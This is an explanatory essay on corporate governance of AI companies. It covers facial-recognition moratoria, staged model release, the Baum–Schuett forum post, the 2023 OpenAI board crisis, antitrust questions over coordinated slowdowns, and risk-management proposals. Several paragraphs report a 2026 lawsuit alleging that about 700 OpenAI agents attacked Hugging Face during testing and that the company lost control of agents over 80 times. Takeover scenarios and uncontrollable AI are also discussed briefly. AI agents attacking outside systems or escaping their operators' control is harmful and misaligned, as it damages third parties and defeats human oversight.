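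Then Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, and protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States. Within one week in June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use, and Microsoft barred American police departments from its service. Cihon and colleagues accept that each company might have acted without the others, though Microsoft's president acknowledged the other two companies' steps. They also suggest that the ACLU's earlier work may have helped bring about these decisions. That is plausible, since the protesters' complaint about racist policing gave new force to existing evidence of biased software. But we can't tell from a single episode whether the protests would have been enough without the research.

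In a summary for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Schuett repeats the survey's main lesson, that the best results often come when several types of actor work together. But workers, investors and the ACLU had all pressed Amazon over Rekognition without success, and workers and investors together failed to stop its AI work for oil extraction. The survey's cases are a convenience sample, so they can't show whether joint campaigns succeed more often than separate ones. They do support the more modest conclusion that joint pressure sometimes works and that an outside event may determine when.

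The restrictions have outlasted the protests, but they do not rule out all sales to police. In 2021, Amazon extended its pause until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). It later told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the policy, which covers police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Asked whether the policy also applied to the FBI, Amazon replied that nothing the Justice Department had disclosed indicated a violation. A former employee alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling the service to police in the United Kingdom, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes because only Amazon and its customers can see how the product is used.

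Microsoft still barred American police departments from using its Azure Face service in 2025. In 2024 it also prohibited police anywhere from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, including body-worn cameras, in uncontrolled settings, Biometric Update reported.

Investors have a harder time at Alphabet and Facebook, because the founders control most of the votes without owning most of the shares. Suppose a company's founders own 10 of its 100 shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founders then have 100 votes and the other shareholders have 90, so the founders can defeat a resolution that every other shareholder supports. At Alphabet, an investor initiative to create a board committee on risks to society failed partly because the founders did not back it.

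Replacing directors is also expensive. Activist investors gained 76 board seats from 205 campaigns in 2019, according to a study that Cihon and colleagues cite. They point out that even a defeated resolution can lead a company to improve, as researchers have documented for environmental and social issues. They are less sure that this will happen with AI, which was still a minor concern for most shareholders in 2021.

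### How OpenAI's caution became an industry question

The staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, began inside OpenAI. The company's 2018 charter committed it to consider safety and security when deciding what research to publish. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in phases because it was worried about harmful uses, and it reviewed the social effects of earlier releases before deciding whether and how to release more advanced versions. Cihon and colleagues infer that managers helped lead this process, partly because the team included OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

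The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, nonprofits, media outlets and government bodies, discussed the question with OpenAI and others, started a project to write guidance on publishing potentially harmful research, and advised the software company Salesforce on the release of its own language model, CTRL. A consortium can do this work more cheaply than its members could separately, because each would have to hire its own experts. The case is good evidence that one company's policy can start an industry-wide discussion, but weaker evidence that the public benefited, because the survey does not establish that phased release prevented any misuse.

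In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a narrower consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, to develop and share safety practices for the most capable models. Its founders know the technology firsthand, but a consortium of developers is also more likely to serve its members at the public's expense, a danger Cihon and colleagues saw in consortia. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree to do. Individual companies still restrict releases on their own, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

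### Whether governments can make companies keep their promises

A government can make a company's voluntary promise legally enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, encourages companies to publish privacy policies and prosecutes those that break them. Cihon and colleagues thought the FTC might treat AI principles the same way, but they doubted how well this would deter companies. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over alleged breaches of its privacy policy, yet the violations continued. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept strict monitoring.

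The fine was unprecedented in size, but it equalled about 27 per cent of Facebook's profit that year, which was nearly $18.5 billion. Spread over the eight years between the settlements, it came to $625 million a year. The authors suggest that a company could regard this as a cost of doing business. Whether that was true for Facebook depends on how much it gained from the violations, which they do not estimate.

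California is now trying something close to what they had in mind. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by about 700 of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its conduct was a public nuisance. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

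California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A court would have to find a million violations by each defendant for the penalties to match Facebook's $5 billion. The orders may therefore matter more than the penalties, unless the court counts a very large number of violations, such as one for every user OpenAI misled.

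The investigation has already revealed information the public lacked. Xinhua reported that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Even a state with subpoena power had trouble learning more. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

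The incident also exposes a weakness in the lifecycle, which places monitoring of a system's effects in the last phase, after release. Cihon and colleagues expected public pressure to focus on systems in use. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so a regulator that examined only released products would have been too late.

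## The case for long-term corporate governance of AI and how it was received

On 3 November 2021, Baum and Schuett published *The case for long-term corporate governance of AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post considers whether influencing AI companies deserves as much effort as, for example, drafting laws. The July survey had explained who can influence these companies but had not addressed that question. The post defines long-term corporate governance of AI as the governance of corporate AI development and deployment that could affect the long-term future, meaning outcomes over millions, billions or even trillions of years. A company's decision about an ordinary product today counts if its effects could last that long.

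GCRI's announcement of the post listed three claims: long-term corporate governance of AI is important, people who focus on AI's long-term effects have neglected it, and they could take practical steps to improve it. Effective altruists commonly judge a cause by these qualities because extra effort should do the most good on a large, solvable problem that few people are working on. Baum and Schuett concluded that people working on long-term AI governance should give companies as much attention and money as they give public policy.

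### Companies as an alignment problem

To argue that corporate governance of AI is important, Baum and Schuett relied partly on GCRI's count, in which 45 of 72 projects aiming at AGI were corporate. They also considered scenarios in which a single AI system takes over the world. A company will probably have built that system, so the outcome may depend on the company's safety and ethical standards. In other scenarios, taken from the researcher Andrew Critch, the outcome depends on the direction of the whole industry. The argument from scenarios is stronger than the count because it assumes only that companies will build the most advanced systems. That assumption has held up so far, though Baum and Schuett acknowledged that governments might come to play a larger part.

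They also described corporate governance as an alignment problem. In AI research, alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what people want. A company that pursues profit when society wants safety presents a similar problem. The comparison gives AI researchers a reason to care about companies, but they can't work out what to do from it, because a company consists of people who can object or resign, and legislators can change its duties.

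Their example was OpenAI. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft created tensions, which may have contributed to some employees leaving to found Anthropic. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit. A dispute over governance can therefore help split a leading developer. It is less clear that the split made AI safer, since it also added a competitor.

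### How neglected was it?

Baum and Schuett searched the forum for "corporate governance" and AI and got six results, compared with 45 for "public policy" and AI. Three of the six were about their own work, and one discussed the windfall clause, a proposed commitment by companies to share extraordinary profits from AI. Another mentioned corporate governance only to exclude it, and the last was an interview with someone who said they knew little about it.

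The authors warned that keyword counts are not definitive. Some of the 45 results were irrelevant, and the other search missed a post about a talk on companies leading in AI governance. "Corporate governance" is also a specialist term that someone writing about Google's military contracts might never use.

A bigger problem is that Baum and Schuett count government regulation as part of corporate governance, so a post about regulating AI companies belongs on both sides of the comparison. They acknowledged that public policy is one way to improve corporate governance, but they did not adjust the figures. Under this broad definition, the subject is clearly important but less neglected than the search suggests. If corporate governance covers only managers, staff and shareholders, the claim of neglect is more plausible, but then they need to show that these people can restrain a company without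 much help from the law.

They also reviewed grants for AI risk from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and found several for public policy but none focused on corporate governance. This count may understate the money available, because an organisation can spend a general grant on many subjects. GovAI, for example, thanked Open Philanthropy for its support in 2021, and later employed Schuett to work on AI regulation and corporate governance. The post noted that staff at AI companies were also working on governance without publishing the details.

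Even so, the forum search found almost nothing substantial by anyone else, which is reasonable evidence that this community had written little on the subject under that name. EA Forum's *Corporate governance* page lists 23 later posts, at least 12 of them about AI companies, including Matthew Wearden's research agenda for corporate governance at leading AI laboratories (2024) and Jan Wehner's list of 15 levers for influencing such companies (2025). Six of the 12 are about OpenAI or its chief executive, so the turmoil there probably attracted more writers than Baum and Schuett's appeal did.

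### From more investment to equal investment

To show that progress was possible, Baum and Schuett proposed building expertise, generating ideas and evaluating priorities. People could gain experience at AI companies, regulators and news organisations, and funders could pay universities and nonprofits to hire researchers. New ideas might include a certification regime for AGI, new corporate structures or better protection for whistleblowers. They wanted this work to be as free as possible from companies' financial interests, which is hard for people who learn the subject while employed by a company.

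People can certainly hire researchers and publish ideas, but it is harder to establish whether companies would then behave differently. Project Maven and the other cases in the July survey suggest that they sometimes would. However, Baum and Schuett had not ranked the available ways to influence companies, so they could not say which a funder should pay for first.

Neglect also gives a reason to move resources towards a field without showing how much to move. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a community spends $90 million on public policy and $10 million on corporate governance. Each doubling of spending in a field adds a fixed amount of good, and that amount is twice as large for public policy. The next dollar then does about 4.5 times as much good in corporate governance, because that field has so little money. Yet the best division of the $100 million is about $67 million for public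 policy and $33 million for corporate governance. An equal division would be best only if a doubling did the same amount of good in both fields, and Baum and Schuett did not estimate how the two compare.

Their evidence therefore supports spending more on corporate governance, but it does not support spending as much on it as on public policy. Equal spending would also be hard to define, because research on AI regulation counts as both.

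### Three comments and 78 citations

The post scored 42 points in readers' votes, the eighth-highest of the 26 posts on the forum's corporate governance page, and drew three comments. One was a short thank-you, and another recommended research on competition law, which became much more relevant in 2026.

The remaining commenter asked whether shareholders might slow a race between AI companies if they owned parts of all of them. Nobody replied. Suppose an investor owns 5 per cent of two rivals. The first rushes out a product and gains $4 billion in value, while the second loses $6 billion. The investor loses $100 million overall and so has a reason to oppose the rush, although the first company's other shareholders favour it. The founders' voting control at Alphabet and Facebook limits what such an investor could do there. The investor would also lose money if the new product were safe and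 better than the rival's, so the incentive is to reduce competition, which does not always improve safety.

The July survey received more attention from academics. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had recorded 78 citations of it by May 2026. That is a respectable number, but researchers can cite a broad survey as background without accepting its arguments, and citations do not measure its effect on companies.

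Schuett wrote the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summaries of both 2021 papers, so they are not outside endorsements. In his summary of *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, he recommended the survey to researchers who wanted an overview of ways to influence AI companies.

### The OpenAI crisis and Tallarita's objection

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The company's charter required the board to benefit all of humanity. Investors, including Microsoft, pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft prepared to hire him with key members of his team. About a week later, Altman was back and OpenAI had appointed new directors, as Board Agenda reported.

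In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) drew five lessons from the crisis. A company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives, but the profit motive will be hard to contain even with an inventive structure. Independent directors also need some positive incentive to pursue the social goal. Making safety profitable would help, as would appointing directors who see the risks differently from the developers. Tallarita suggested that the board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts to offer that different view.

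In a review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend each other's work, the law professor Matteo Gatti explained why the profit motive is so hard to contain. Even if a company has strict rules, a rival can hire its staff and use their knowledge without following those rules. By hiring Altman's team, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company whose ban on pursuing profit had no loopholes would also raise less money than rivals with vaguer commitments, because investors want a return.

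Tallarita's final warning was about catastrophe. No contract can cover everything, so corporate governance gives someone the right to decide how to handle unforeseen problems. That right is worthless if nobody can switch off the AI. Tallarita therefore concluded that corporate governance could help during a transition but could not replace government, and recommended legal controls like those for nuclear proliferation.

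Much of this disagreement with Baum and Schuett is about the meaning of "corporate governance". They define it to include regulation, so it would cover Tallarita's legal controls, but this does not address his argument about private arrangements. The July survey describes workers and investors as people who can push a company towards the public interest. At OpenAI, investors and the threat of losing staff helped to reverse a decision by a board with a public mission. The case shows that workers and investors can push in either direction, though it was not simply a contest between safety and profit, since the board gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason for its decision.

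People who accept both kinds of governance may still disagree about where to put their effort. A 2024 forum post, read aloud in The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), argues that profit incentives increasingly make companies' structures, safety guidelines and policy work ineffective, which would be a reason to place less hope in internal governance. The legal scholar Leo Strine (2025) stresses the "enduring importance" of external regulation and the danger of letting corporations undermine it, but also considers how internal governance might adapt to AI.

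Strine's combination of corporate governance and regulation is more convincing than a choice between them. Regulators depend on people inside a company to find and report problems, and companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models commit to assigning these responsibilities. Regulation also shares one of the limits Tallarita found in corporate governance, because a government could not switch off an uncontrollable AI either. Government controls would have to work before an AI reached that point.

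### When competitors agree to slow down

The forum comment about competition law cited work by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield on reconciling that law with cooperation between AI developers. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts agreements between rivals because customers are usually worse off when companies stop competing. But a company that pauses alone to make its AI safer may lose customers to one that carries on. Companies could avoid that risk by agreeing to pause together, but the agreement could be illegal.

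Five years later this was a practical question. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

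Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

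The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). An agreement is harder to prove than the statements themselves, because executives can all favour a slowdown without promising one another anything. Altman, for example, welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements and said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin work. The companies were also in contact privately, and OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Those talks show that the companies had an opportunity to agree on a slower pace, but companies can also discuss safety without making such an agreement.

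Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator quoted by Huamani, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the exemption companies wanted as broad. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

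Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of this work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them several ways to cooperate, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance.

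How much an agreement between companies limits competition depends on what they agree to do. Two companies that tell each other about a dangerous flaw can still compete on price, quality and release dates. If they agree to delay their next models, they give up some of that competition, and outsiders must judge whether they did it for safety or profit. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would make a private agreement unnecessary, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. Baum and Schuett's broad definition is useful here because managers who want to slow down may be unable to do so safely or profitably until a government acts.

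### From nine groups to risk managers

Schuett later studied how AI companies manage risk and was particularly interested in lessons from banking. In a comment from the forum account jonasschuett, he reported that GovAI had advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on its draft framework for managing AI risk. GovAI wanted the institute to recommend that organisations set up an internal audit team to continually check whether using the framework had improved their risk management.

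He developed a related idea in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), which addresses the problem that it is often unclear who in an organisation is responsible for AI risk. In the three-lines model, which banks use widely, the managers who run an activity are also responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors independently check whether both groups are doing their jobs. At an AI company, a research team might assess its own model, a risk team might question the assessment, and an auditor might report to the board on whether the process worked. This makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is checking, although all three groups still work for the company.

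Schuett also worked on the design of AI ethics boards and on a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society. The survey found overwhelming support for many safety and governance practices, according to GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page. It gave companies and regulators a list of broadly supported measures, which the 2021 texts had not provided. However, expert support does not show that a measure works, and some of the experts came from the companies that would have to adopt the measures.

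Schuett now uses the name Jonas Freund. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Schuett's old web address as Freund's, and LawAI's *Jonas Freund* profile includes the 2022 paper on the three lines. Freund's legal education and membership of an OECD expert group also match those in the OECD's *Jonas Schuett* profile.

Freund leads GovAI's Risk Management Team, which GovAI set up in 2025 as its research staff grew from 11 to 17. That year its researchers proposed ways for outsiders to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. They also criticised policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similarly risky model. Under such policies, one careless company can lower standards at all the others. In 2026 Freund published a proposal for rigorous outside audits of leading AI companies' safety and security claims. The proposal addresses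 the same information asymmetry as the 2021 certification paper.

### Baum's turn to citizens

Baum (2026) moved further from the 2021 approach in a July 2026 statement on his website. He criticised his own profession for giving politically neutral advice directly to officials, which "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process". He now thinks experts should help citizens organise and campaign for better policies. The 2021 post had mainly asked for more expertise and research, and more funding for both.

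The change came from Baum's worries about American democracy, not from a new belief that AI is about to take over. In a 2024 paper, he assessed large language models against seven conditions for a takeover and found that they fell short on all seven. In 2026 he still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, though with "some worrying uncertainty".

Baum cites the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War, as evidence that organising works. He also says that climate campaigners failed in the 2010s with a narrow insider strategy and succeeded after they involved the grassroots. Both histories are suggestive, but other causes were also at work. According to Baum, citizens who opposed nuclear power campaigned for the wrong thing because they misjudged the risks. He wants technical experts to inform what citizens fight for.

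His example from AI is the opposition to data centres, which he says is shifting policy and hurting AI companies' business models. Residents can find out about a planned data centre and object before anyone builds it. It is much harder for them to find out how a company tests a model or who can stop its release, and blocking a data centre gives them no say in either.
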